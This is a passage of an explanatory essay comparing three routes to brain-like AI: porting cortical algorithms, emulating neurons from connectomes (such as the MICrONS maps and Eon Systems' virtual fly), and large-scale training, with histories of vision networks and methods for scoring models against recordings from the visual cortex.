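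The writer Timothy B. Lee compared brains with the weather, where small errors in a model grow until the forecast is useless. Hanson replied that the weather is not a signal processor, and pointed to the 200,000 people who then had artificial ears. Lee (2011), in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, answered that nobody made those devices by scanning an ear. Engineers had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electrical signals, and used that knowledge to build something new that did the same job. Lee is right. Granger uses the same implants as a precedent for porting algorithms. The implants show that a substitute can ignore most of an organ's physical detail, but not that anyone can build one without knowing what the organ does.

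Lee also argued that people can know all the parts of a system and still be unable to compute its behaviour. His example was protein folding, which he thought computers were unlikely to solve in our lifetimes. About ten years later, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold was predicting the shapes of most proteins well. It learned from known structures instead of simulating the physics, so Lee was wrong about predicting protein shapes, though not necessarily about simulating how proteins fold.

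Hanson's argument from signals is more convincing for what a neuron does in one second than for how it changes over a year. Learning alters synapses through slow chemistry inside the cell, and nobody knows how much of that chemistry a model must include. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is unresolved which biological details matter, and their candidates include hormones, particular proteins and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells).

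### Two small systems that resist explanation

The stomach circuit of lobsters and crabs, Byrnes's example of a wiring diagram that explained little, also shows a difficulty with copying cells. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell circuit, varying the properties of the cells and the strengths of the synapses. Very different combinations produced almost the same rhythm, so knowing an animal's wiring and rhythm is not enough to work out its cell properties and synapse strengths. In the real circuit, chemicals called neuromodulators can also change the rhythm without changing the wiring.

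Filling the gaps with averages is risky too. In 2002 Jorge Golowasch, Marder and colleagues used a model neuron to show that averaging the settings of cells that behave alike can produce a cell that behaves differently from all of them. But if many combinations of settings work, a copy doesn't have to match the original's exactly.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a system that people already understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, with minor changes, the Atari game console. Enthusiasts had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and traced how its 3,510 transistors connect. From this map they wrote a simulator that gives the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as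 the chip's behaviours, counted each time a transistor switched on as a spike, and analysed the data as they would recordings from a brain.

| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the other 385 stopped one or two | No transistor is specialised for a game. Each belongs to a general part, such as an adder |
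| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with strong preferences | The examples they examined had no direct role in setting brightness |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms much like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Checking whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Some real influences between parts | In one game, it missed the effect of the accumulator, which holds results, on other registers |
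| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | How the chip processes information |

An engineering student learns that the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out on numbers held in registers, and moves on to the next. None of the methods produced that description, even with perfect data. A less careful researcher could have mistakenly concluded that a particular transistor was dedicated to running the game Donkey Kong.

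Jonas and Kording call this a naive use of the methods. They recorded the chip only while it started up the games, and they suggest that making it repeat a single operation would have told them more. Vision researchers often design experiments around one function. For example, Chang and Tsao generated faces to test a specific prediction about each cell. The chip study is therefore better evidence against collecting huge amounts of data and hoping that an explanation emerges than against studying the brain in general.

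It is also an example of successful copying. The simulator runs the games because it has an accurate map of the chip and a good model of a transistor, and nobody needs to know what the registers are for to run it. This is Hanson's argument on a small scale. But the chip has one type of transistor, with three terminals and predictable behaviour, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, most of them with thousands of inputs.

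### Maps of a cubic millimetre and a whole fly

In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that it was impossible to ask for things like "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue" and the firing of all its neurons. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes something close to that. The MICrONS project recorded about 76,000 excitatory neurons in V1 and three neighbouring areas of one mouse while it watched films and artificial patterns. The team then cut the same piece of cortex into almost 28,000 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick, and photographing them with five electron microscopes took six months. Software traced more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses in the images, and people have corrected the tracing for some of the neurons.

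MICrONS started as a search for algorithms. Quanta Magazine's *Mapping the Brain to Build Better Machines* reported that the American intelligence agency behind it hoped to revolutionise machine learning, and that each of three teams was to write vision programs based on what it found. But the results that Bae and colleagues highlight are about the brain, such as the finding that excitatory neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other, both within and between areas. That rule describes the wiring but not what the circuit computes. Researchers also trained a digital twin on the recordings, which *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* uses to relate what the neurons do to their anatomy.

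Mapping brains has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original connectome of the worm *C. elegans* cost $16,500 per neuron, compared with about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that human proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion for a whole mouse brain. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, thinks that new ways of labelling and tracing neurons could cut the cost of the entire mouse map to about $100 million.

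Recording activity is harder. According to Schons, no one has recorded every neuron in the brain of any adult animal. The best attempt recorded about half the neurons of an immobilized worm for a few minutes. Recordings supply the settings that a wiring diagram lacks, such as how quickly each cell recovers after firing. Schons considers this shortage of data a bigger obstacle than computing power, at least for small animals.

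The fruit fly is the only animal with legs for which researchers have nearly complete maps of both the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. A map of a fly's brain published in 2024 contains about 140,000 neurons. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's central nervous system, made with the Janelia research campus and others, and called it the largest brain map so far.

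### A fly brain in a virtual body

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly's wiring diagram into a working model. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge, and fires when its voltage passes a threshold. When the team stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to neurons that control feeding, in a pattern that roughly matched recordings from real flies. The model also reproduced a circuit for grooming. Schons notes that most of the virtual brain was inactive during the feeding test, and that the model could not fly, socialise or learn.

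Shiu later became head of engineering at Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco that connected this model to a simulated body. In March 2026 the company released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains where each part of the virtual fly came from.

| Part of the virtual fly | Source |
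|---|---|
| Which neurons connect | The fly connectome |
| Whether a synapse excites or inhibits | A guess at the chemical it releases |
| How a neuron responds to its inputs | A simple formula that ignores the cell's shape |
| The body, with 87 joints | An X-ray scan of a fly |
| Leg movements in walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| How brain activity steers the body | Links set by hand from a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of the brain |
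| Vision | A separate model of the visual system, with little effect so far on what the fly does |
| Learning, hunger and hormones | Largely missing |

The connectome helps determine when the fly turns, grooms or eats, while the trained controllers determine how its six legs move. Eon Systems compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine, and says the demonstration does not prove that wiring alone can produce the fly's full range of behaviour.

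In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed how little can be concluded from lifelike walking. They connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body. They wired 148 sensors in the body to the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained a separate artificial network by trial and error to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. Only the added network learned, and they think that randomly connected neurons would have worked just as well as the worm's.

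An obvious test is to replace the connectome with random wiring and see whether the behaviour persists. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of Janelia said that without details of how Eon built its fly, it was unclear whether the model was more accurate than a random network. Shiu conceded that the fly was "not a full blown copy". Walking is the least informative part of the video, since the controllers would produce it anyway. The circuits for feeding and grooming are better evidence for copying, because Shiu's team had compared them with real flies before the virtual body existed.

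The male fly's map prompted many amateur projects in September 2026. *Fly Rig Anatomy* describes one that runs all 166,700 neurons on a home computer, with a webcam for eyes and a small walking machine for legs. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the projects whose code was available and found that most lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The simulated fly that appeared to play the video game Beat Saber had been overtrained on one song and made little use of what it saw. These projects show that running a simplified fly brain is now easy, but it is much harder to establish whether the simulation does what a fly's brain does.

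### Fixing the wiring and training the rest

There is a method between copying cells and working out an algorithm. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, took the wiring of a circuit from a connectome and found the missing settings by training the circuit to do its job. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Apart from the cells that sense light directly, each neuron's voltage V follows this rule:

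τ × dV/dt = V₀ − V + Σⱼ wⱼ × max(0, Vⱼ)

The voltage drifts back towards a resting level V₀, at a speed that depends on τ, while each input neuron j pushes it up or down. An input neuron has no effect until its own voltage Vⱼ rises above zero. The strength of each connection is:

wⱼ = ± a × nⱼ

Here nⱼ is the number of synapses counted in the connectome, and the sign depends on whether the connection excites or inhibits. The constant a, the strength of a single synapse, is the same for every pair of neurons of the same two types, so ten synapses from one type to another are twice as strong as five. Because neurons of one type also share τ and V₀, the whole network has only 734 unknown numbers, compared with more than a million without the connectome.

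The team then showed the network videos and adjusted the 734 numbers by backpropagation until a small added network could estimate how each part of the scene was moving. The added network received only one instant of the main network's activity at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself. The training used no recordings from flies. The team built 50 such models from different starting points and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier experiments.

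Taken together, the ten models correctly predicted whether cells respond more to light or to dark for all 32 types where the answer was known. They also identified the fly's two main families of motion-detecting cells, T4 and T5, and predicted no preference for direction in the cells that feed them. Getting all of this right required both the real wiring and training. Models with the real wiring but random settings still got light and dark right but predicted poorly which cells detect motion. Predictions were poor overall when the models were trained with only a rough map of which cell types connect.

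The method has a weakness like the one in the lobster circuit. In some of the 50 models, a cell called T4c responded to upward motion, as it does in real flies. In others it responded to downward motion or had no preferred direction. The average task errors for these three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, which differed too little to identify the correct models. A single measurement from a real fly can identify them, and the models with the right direction for T4c also had the right responses in two of the cells that feed it. The model leaves out neuromodulators and direct electrical connections between cells, and covers only one of the circuit's functions.

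In Marr's terms, Lappalainen and colleagues used the top level (what the circuit is for) and part of the bottom level (how its cells connect) to find what lies between. Their method gives someone copying a circuit the missing settings, but only if the circuit's purpose is already known. Detecting motion is a well-defined task, but for most of the cortex, nobody could say with confidence what to train the model to do.

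Researchers can also use a connectome to guess what cells do. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the fly's wiring to predict that six types of cell signal the orientation of what the fly sees, much like the cells Hubel and Wiesel found in V1. If experiments confirm this, connectomes will be useful for finding algorithms as well as for copying cells.

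### Whether cells are easier to model than functions

Hanson's argument fails if a cell is harder to imitate than the job it helps to do. AI programs now do many things that brains do, while no one has a faithful model of even a worm, which is a reason to think cells are harder. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons acknowledges critics' point that there is still no convincing digital worm, although the worm's wiring diagram dates from 1986. Schons blames a lack of recordings, which is partly due to crawling worms twisting too much for software to follow their neurons. That explanation is reasonable, but it also weakens Hanson's case, because a cell whose job is simple in principle may have settings that are very hard to measure. Even a single model neuron with a few synapses has at least hundreds of settings.

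A good test of copying would be a simulated worm or fly whose cell models come from measurements of cells, without any training on the behaviour being tested. The simulation would have to predict what the real animal does after an experimenter silences particular neurons, change with experience as the animal does, and clearly outperform the same model with shuffled wiring. If the same cell models then worked in another individual's wiring map, most of Hanson's claim would hold, since each type of cell would need modelling only once.

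Two other results would favour looking for algorithms. The first is that models of small brains keep improving as researchers add molecular detail. That would mean that, contrary to Hanson's expectation, neurons don't shut out physical detail. The second is a short program, based on an account of what a circuit is for, that predicts the circuit's responses to new inputs as well as a cell-by-cell model does. The fly's motion circuit is modest evidence for this side, because the wiring was not enough until the team added the circuit's purpose.

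Some of these tests may be possible soon. In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported an estimate that full emulations of a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish could take three to eight years, and that a human emulation would probably take a few decades.

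## The case that training reaches the same abilities without the brain

Unlike people who want to port the brain's algorithms or copy its cells, the third group starts from a general learning method. They expect a system trained with enough data and computing power to develop its own way of seeing, speaking or planning.

### The bitter lesson

The classic statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton (2019), a computer scientist best known for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Sutton argues that the price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, but AI researchers tend to work as if the amount available to them will stay about the same. If it did, almost the only way to improve a program would be to build in what people know about the problem. Doing so helps at first, and researchers enjoy it, but progress levels off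 and someone with a faster computer and a more general method overtakes them. Sutton names search (trying out many possibilities) and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation.

Sutton's examples come from several fields. In 1997 a program relying on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Early vision programs searched for edges or simple solid shapes, but he says researchers have now discarded those methods. He concludes that people should build into programs only the methods for making discoveries, because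 the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex".

Sutton's essay is a weaker argument against porting than it first appears. He objects to "building in how we think we think", which means knowledge from introspection or expertise, whereas a port would rely on measurements of neurons. A port could also copy a learning rule, and Sutton has no objection to general learning rules, wherever they come from. His lesson counts against writing edge detectors or face axes into a program by hand, since a brain at least partly learns these. It counts much less against porting the procedure that learns them, which is roughly what Byrnes hopes to find in the neocortex.

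Chess and Go are also favourable examples for Sutton, because a program can generate as many practice games as it needs. Vision is a harder test, because it is the one function that people often say has already been ported from the brain.

### The neocognitron

The history usually starts with Kunihiko Fukushima's *Neocognitron* (1980). Fukushima thought that conventional experiments alone would almost certainly not reveal how the brain recognises patterns, so he built a model that could recognise them. He took its structure from Hubel and Wiesel. "S-cells", like simple cells, match small patterns. "C-cells", like complex cells, each respond when any of several S-cells detects the same pattern at neighbouring positions. The program has three pairs of S-cell and C-cell layers, and each C-cell in the last pair covers the whole image of 16 by 16 pixels.

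Fukushima knew that Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy was partly wrong. For example, some fibres from the lateral geniculate nucleus go straight to complex cells. He treated the hierarchy as an outline of the main flow of signals and guessed that the same pattern continued to the top, where each cell would respond to one whole shape. Such cells are called grandmother cells, and the visual cortex doesn't seem to have them.

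The neocognitron learned without labels. When an S-cell responded more strongly than its rivals, the program strengthened its connections from whichever inputs were active:

increase = q × c × u

Here u is the activity of the input cell, c is a fixed factor that shrinks with distance from the centre of the receptive field, and q sets the speed of learning. The program then made the same change to every S-cell that detected that pattern elsewhere in the image. This sharing of connection strengths later became the defining feature of convolutional networks. It did not come from neuroscience because, as Fukushima admitted, nobody knew whether real synapses change together in this way.

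After training on the digits 0 to 4, shown twenty times each in random positions, the program had a separate final cell for each digit. It still recognised the digits when Fukushima moved them, distorted them or added noise. It could also learn all ten digits, but only with carefully chosen settings and order of presentation, and small changes made the results much worse.

### Learning from labelled errors

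Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, used a similar layout to read postal codes from American mail. They pointed out the resemblance to the neocognitron and one notable difference, which was that their network learned from labelled examples by backpropagation. For each example, this method works out how the network's error E would change if each connection strength, or weight, w changed slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

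new w = w − ε × ∂E/∂w

If a weight is 0.5, the error rises at a rate of 2 per unit of weight, and the step size ε is 0.01, then the new weight is 0.5 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. Fukushima's rule strengthens whatever a cell already responds to, whereas this rule changes each cell, including those in the first layer, according to whether the final answer was right. In an earlier version of the digit reader, people chose the weights in the first few layers by hand.

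Sharing weights made the training manageable. The network's first layer has 2,304 units with 26 connections each, or 59,904 in total. But the units form four groups, and all the units in a group use the same 26 weights, so training has to find only 104 weights. The whole network has 98,442 connections but only 2,578 weights to learn. After about three days of training on a workstation, it misclassified 3.4% of the test digits.

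Le Cun and colleagues justified this layout without appealing to the brain. They argued that shapes consist of local features and that a detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful in others.

### HMAX, the closest thing to a port

HMAX ("Hierarchical Model and X"), which Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio published in 1999, was a more serious attempt to reproduce what the cortex does. They built it to explain recordings from IT cells in macaques, according to Georgetown University, where Riesenhuber has his laboratory.

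The main novelty of HMAX was that its pooling cells take the largest of their inputs instead of adding them up. In a cell with three inputs, a clear match at one position might give responses of 0.9, 0 and 0, while clutter that vaguely resembles the pattern everywhere might give 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. Adding gives 0.9 in both cases, but the largest value is 0.9 for the match and 0.3 for the clutter, so a cell that takes the maximum can tell them apart.

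*A Neuromorphic Approach to Computer Vision*, by Serre and Poggio, describes a later version that correctly labelled about 55% of pictures in a collection of 101 kinds of object, where guessing would score below 1%. This was comparable to some of the best programs of the time. The program did most of its learning from unlabelled images, one layer at a time, and needed labels only for the last stage. A related program with fewer layers and less tolerance of changes in position and size scored higher, which weakens the case that HMAX did well because it resembled the cortex. Serre and Poggio still expected progress in neuroscience to directly benefit computer vision and AI over the next decade.

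### AlexNet and the ImageNet contest

AlexNet brought the next big advance two years later. The annual ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, gave each team about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. A program had five guesses at the label of each test picture. The table gives the winners' error rates from Russakovsky (2014), except for 2011, which comes from Deng, Berg and colleagues (2012), *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012*.

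| Year | Winning method | Error with five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Features designed by hand | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Features designed by hand | 26% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, a convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, a deeper convolutional network | 6.7% |

The organisers changed some categories before the 2011 and 2012 contests, so the first three rates are only roughly comparable. A version of AlexNet trained with extra pictures had an error rate of 15.3% in 2012. That year's runner-up still used hand-designed features and had an error rate of 26.2%, according to ImageNet (2012).

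Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe AlexNet as five convolutional layers followed by three ordinary ones, with 60 million weights. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards. They also borrowed from neuroscience the idea of reducing a unit's activity when its neighbours are very active, much as in Heeger's normalisation formula for V1. This lowered the five-guess error by 1.2 percentage points. In another respect, they made the units less like neurons. Earlier artificial units usually had an output that levels off, as the firing of real cells does. AlexNet's units output max(0, x), which has no upper limit, because networks of such units learn several times faster.

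Krizhevsky and colleagues write in a prologue added in 2017 that neuroscientists and psychologists had proposed a hierarchy of feature detectors but "had no idea how such a hierarchy could be learned". Researchers had known since the 1980s that backpropagation could learn one, but they lacked enough labelled data and computing power. The prologue concludes that "learning beats programming" for complicated tasks of this kind. Sutton reached a similar conclusion two years later.

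Progress came from better algorithms as well as more data and faster chips, and people still had to invent those algorithms, even if they didn't find them in the brain. In a companion contest, programs had to find every object in a picture and draw a box around each one. The winning score rose from 22.6% in 2013 to 43.9% in 2014. Russakovsky estimates that each source of extra training data added only one to four percentage points, and credits most of the improvement to better algorithms.

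### Edge filters that nobody specified

AlexNet's weights started as small random numbers. After training, many of the 96 filters in its first layer were striped patches at various angles and widths, and others were blobs of colour. The striped ones look much like Gabor filters, the standard model of V1's simple cells. Krizhevsky and colleagues had set the size of each filter, 11 by 11 pixels, and had made the network use the same filters across the whole image, but they had not designed any of the filters to detect edges.

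The two graphics cards exchanged signals only at certain layers. The filters on one card mostly ignored colour, while those on the other mostly responded to it, and this split appeared in every run, whatever the random starting weights.

This is good evidence for the training view. Edge detection is the best understood part of the ventral stream and the easiest to write as code, yet the network learned it without anyone writing it. An engineer who had never heard of Hubel and Wiesel could have discovered edge detectors by looking inside the network. Later layers are harder to compare with later visual areas by eye, so researchers measure brain alignment, or how well a model's activity predicts recordings from the brain.

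### Attention across the whole image

Convolution itself later proved optional. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, a network originally designed for machine translation, to pictures with as few changes as possible. Their vision transformer cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and processes them as a language model processes words.

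The main operation is attention, which lets each patch collect information from every other. The network computes three lists of numbers for each patch: a query q, a key k and a value v. It then compares the query of patch i with the key of every patch j to get a score, and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √D and Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

Here D is the length of each list, and the sum runs over all the patches. The new description of patch i is the sum of all the values vⱼ, each multiplied by its share Aᵢⱼ. For three patches with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the shares would be 67%, 24% and 9%. Training determines how the network computes the queries, keys and values, and so which patches attend to which.

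A V1 cell's receptive field covers a small part of the scene, but a vision transformer can combine information from opposite corners of a picture in its first layer. It also starts with no information about which patches of the picture are neighbours. It learns this from the pictures, and after training, its position codes for nearby patches are similar.

Vision transformers did worse than convolutional networks of comparable size when trained on 1.3 million pictures, but overtook them on larger collections. After training on 303 million pictures, the best transformer labelled 88.55% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly with a single guess, compared with 87.54% for a large convolutional network trained on the same collection. In a more controlled comparison, the transformers needed a quarter to a half as much computation to reach the same performance. Dosovitskiy and colleagues summarise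 this as "large scale training trumps inductive bias", where inductive bias means the assumptions that designers build into a network.

Through training, the network learned some of what its designers had left out. In the early layers, some parts of the network attended only to nearby patches, while others attended to most of the picture. The average distance over which the network attended also grew from layer to layer, much as receptive fields grow from V1 to IT. There was less local attention when the team put a convolutional network in front of the transformer, which suggests that local attention had been doing the job of convolution.

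### Whether the layout was the algorithm

DiCarlo's essay for the MIT School of Science suggests the obvious reply to Sutton that the layered design was the algorithm engineers borrowed from the brain, and training only filled in the details. The table shows how much each system drew from neuroscience.

| System | From neuroscience | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Neocognitron | Layers, local filters, pooling | Identical filters across the image |
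| Le Cun's digit reader | A layout like the neocognitron's | Backpropagation, labelled digits |
| HMAX | Layers, local filters and pooling, designed to explain recordings from IT | Labels for the last stage |
| AlexNet | Layers, local filters, pooling, competition between neighbouring units | Backpropagation, 1.2 million labelled photographs, graphics cards |
| Vision transformer | Layers, and little else | Attention across the whole image, backpropagation, up to 303 million labelled pictures |

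The reply is partly right. Sutton concedes that modern vision networks keep convolution and "certain kinds of invariances". Krizhevsky and colleagues thought that even ImageNet was too small to teach a network everything about recognising objects, so the network needed prior knowledge, which convolution supplied. Convolution also greatly reduced the number of weights. With two graphics cards and the data of 2012, a network without it would probably have failed. GoogLeNet's designers also took some inspiration from the Hebbian principle that neurons that are active together strengthen their connections.

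But a layout is a small part of an algorithm. It doesn't specify what each filter should detect or how the next layer should combine the results, and training supplied both. HMAX had the same general layout as AlexNet and was much more faithful to the cortex, yet it was AlexNet that transformed computer vision. The comparison is imperfect because the two programs were tested differently and AlexNet was far larger. Still, the most obvious differences are that AlexNet used backpropagation through every layer, a huge set of labels and more computing power, which proponents of the training view think are what matter.

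Engineers could also have arrived at the layout without neuroscience, because Le Cun's reasons for it were facts about shapes. No one can know whether they would have done so as early as 1980. Hubel and Wiesel's work may have saved the field many years, which would make it valuable even if engineers would eventually have managed without it.

The layers of a convolutional network are only loosely like the brain's. Antikythera's *Ourselves* notes that these networks often have dozens or hundreds of layers and send signals only forwards, while the visual cortex has few stages and many feedback loops. The engineers who built AlexNet did not copy those loops. The difference is partly in how steps are counted, since a circuit with loops can reuse the same cells and do in a hundred time steps what a one-way network does in a hundred layers.

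Machine vision is therefore an example of loose inspiration and a weak precedent for porting. Engineers took an outline that neuroscientists had drawn by 1962, and later discoveries, such as the face patches and their codes, had little to do with the breakthrough. The outline was most useful when data were scarce, which matters for the rest of the brain because some abilities may never have the equivalent of 303 million labelled pictures. Children can learn to recognise a new object from a handful of examples, as Serre and Poggio emphasise, and neither AlexNet nor the vision transformer came close to that when learning from scratch.

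### AI in December 2026

By December 2026, trained networks had gone far beyond recognising objects, and none of the results described here relied on a newly decoded cortical algorithm. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A month earlier, an OpenAI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard some logic problems are for computers, as Lance Fortnow (October 2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.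 Leading models scored below 1% on a reasoning test when the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3*. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Models that prove theorems support the training view more strongly than the history of vision does. A defender of porting can point to Hubel and Wiesel's layers as an outline for computer vision, but neuroscientists had no comparable outline for proving theorems. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train many of these models, does have a counterpart in the brain's dopamine signals, but computer scientists had developed its main methods before neuroscientists recognised the connection.

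Brains also contributed to language models by producing the enormous amount of writing the models learn from, including centuries of mathematics. Training on this writing lets a network acquire many products of human thought without anyone knowing how the brain produced them. It helps less with abilities that leave little written trace, such as handling unfamiliar objects or learning a new skill from a few attempts.

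## Whether the visual cortex is understood or only predicted

Neural networks trained to label photographs also predict how cells in the visual cortex respond to new images, often better than any theory of those cells does. Researchers disagree about whether predicting these responses amounts to understanding the cortex. The answer matters because the argument for porting the brain's algorithms to computers starts from the claim that neuroscientists largely understand the algorithm of vision.

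In a discussion of *The Growth of My Pessimism* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter thought that neuroscientists understand V1 only because the signals there have gone through so few transformations. The commenter thought that they do not understand V4, roughly halfway along the ventral stream, and that even if they knew which functions it contributes to, they would not know how it contributes to them. Another commenter replied that vision software was already approaching the abilities of mammals, so people building AI had no need to understand V4.

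Software that recognises objects as well as an animal may contain nothing like the visual area V4, in which case it is not a port of V4. A program that responds to each image as V4 cells do is a better candidate, even if no one can explain why it works. Rough versions of such programs now exist.

### Scoring a network against a brain

To measure brain alignment, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, follow the usual procedure:

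1. Show the same images to the network and to an animal or person, and record how both respond.
2. On most of the images, fit a linear map, which predicts each cell's firing as a weighted sum of the outputs of one layer of the network.
3. Use the map to predict the responses to the remaining images, and calculate the correlation between predictions and recordings.
4. Divide by the highest correlation that the noise in the recordings allows.

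If the layer has n units with outputs u₁ to uₙ, the map predicts a firing rate r:

r = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + b

The fitting procedure chooses the weights w and the constant b to make this quantity as small as possible:

Σ (recorded rate − predicted rate)² + α × Σ wᵢ²

The left sum runs over the images, and the right sum penalises large weights, with α setting the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a layer with thousands of units could match a few hundred recordings almost perfectly by chance and then fail to predict the responses to new images.

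For one cell and a layer with only two units, three images are enough to fit the map (without a penalty), and four others test it.

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Predicted rate | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Fitting 2 | 2 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Fitting 3 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Test 1 | 0 | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| Test 2 | 1 | 1 | 19 | 25 |
| Test 3 | 0 | 4 | 21 | 15 |
| Test 4 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 25 |

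The fitting images give r = 10u₁ + 4u₂ + 5. On the test images, the predictions and the recordings both average 20. The predictions differ from that average by −7, −1, 1 and 7, and the recordings by −5, 5, −5 and 5. Multiplying the paired differences and adding the products gives 35 − 5 − 5 + 35 = 60. The squares of each set of differences add up to 100, so the correlation is 60 / (√100 × √100) = 0.6.

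A cell's response to the same image varies from one showing to the next, so even a perfect model could not predict it exactly. Suppose a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with a cell's responses, and repeated showings of the same images reveal that a perfect model could reach only 0.75. The model's alignment score is then 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8. Some papers instead report the share of explainable variation that the model accounts for, which is the square of this score, or 0.64. One paper may therefore report 80% and another 64% for the same model.

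### From predicting cells to controlling them

This line of work began in 2014 with a study by Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues. They searched for network designs that were good at recognising objects, then compared the resulting network with recordings from macaques viewing 5,760 pictures of objects on unrelated backgrounds. The network's top layer explained about half of the explainable variation in IT, and a lower layer did the same for V4. The researchers used the recordings only to fit the linear map. Across many candidate networks, those that recognised objects better also predicted IT better, so learning the task seems to make a network's representation more like the brain's.

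In 2018 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced Brain-Score, which ranks models by how closely they match the brain. It combines a model's scores for V1, V2, V4 and IT with a measure of how closely its behaviour in recognising objects matches people's. They found that once networks labelled about 70% of ImageNet's pictures correctly, further gains in accuracy no longer reliably made them more brain-like.

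Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and DiCarlo set a harder test in 2019. They fitted a network to about 100 recording sites in area V4 of three macaques, then used it to design images. A program started from random noise and changed the pixels to raise the predicted firing of a chosen site. When the monkeys saw the images, about two thirds of the sites fired more than they had for any natural picture in the experiment, typically by around 40%. The team also tried to excite one site while keeping its neighbours quiet, and partly succeeded even where the sites' receptive fields overlapped.

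A model that had only picked up coincidences in a set of photographs could not have done this. But the images look like swirling abstract textures and don't make clear what the cells detect. The model was also less accurate on these synthetic images, explaining little more than half of the explainable variation, compared with nearly 90% for ordinary pictures.

Benjamin Cowley, Patricia Stan, Jonathan Pillow and Matthew Smith came closer to an explanation in a 2023 preprint. They trained a group of large networks directly on recordings from monkey V4, and these networks together predicted new responses about 50% more accurately than the usual networks trained to label objects. They then compressed the group into a separate small network for each neuron, with about 5,000 times fewer parameters and almost no loss of accuracy. They tested the small networks by using them to design images, including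 some that should excite a cell as much as possible, and showing these images to the monkeys.

The small networks were simple enough to analyze. Their early filters were similar from cell to cell, and the cells differed mainly in how a later step combined the filters' outputs. The team traced the full calculation in one network that responded to dots. This work is the best answer to the commenter who thought that neuroscientists no longer understood visual processing by the time it reached V4. But it covers cells one at a time and doesn't explain how V4 came to have these cells or what IT does with their signals.

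### A digital twin of the mouse visual cortex

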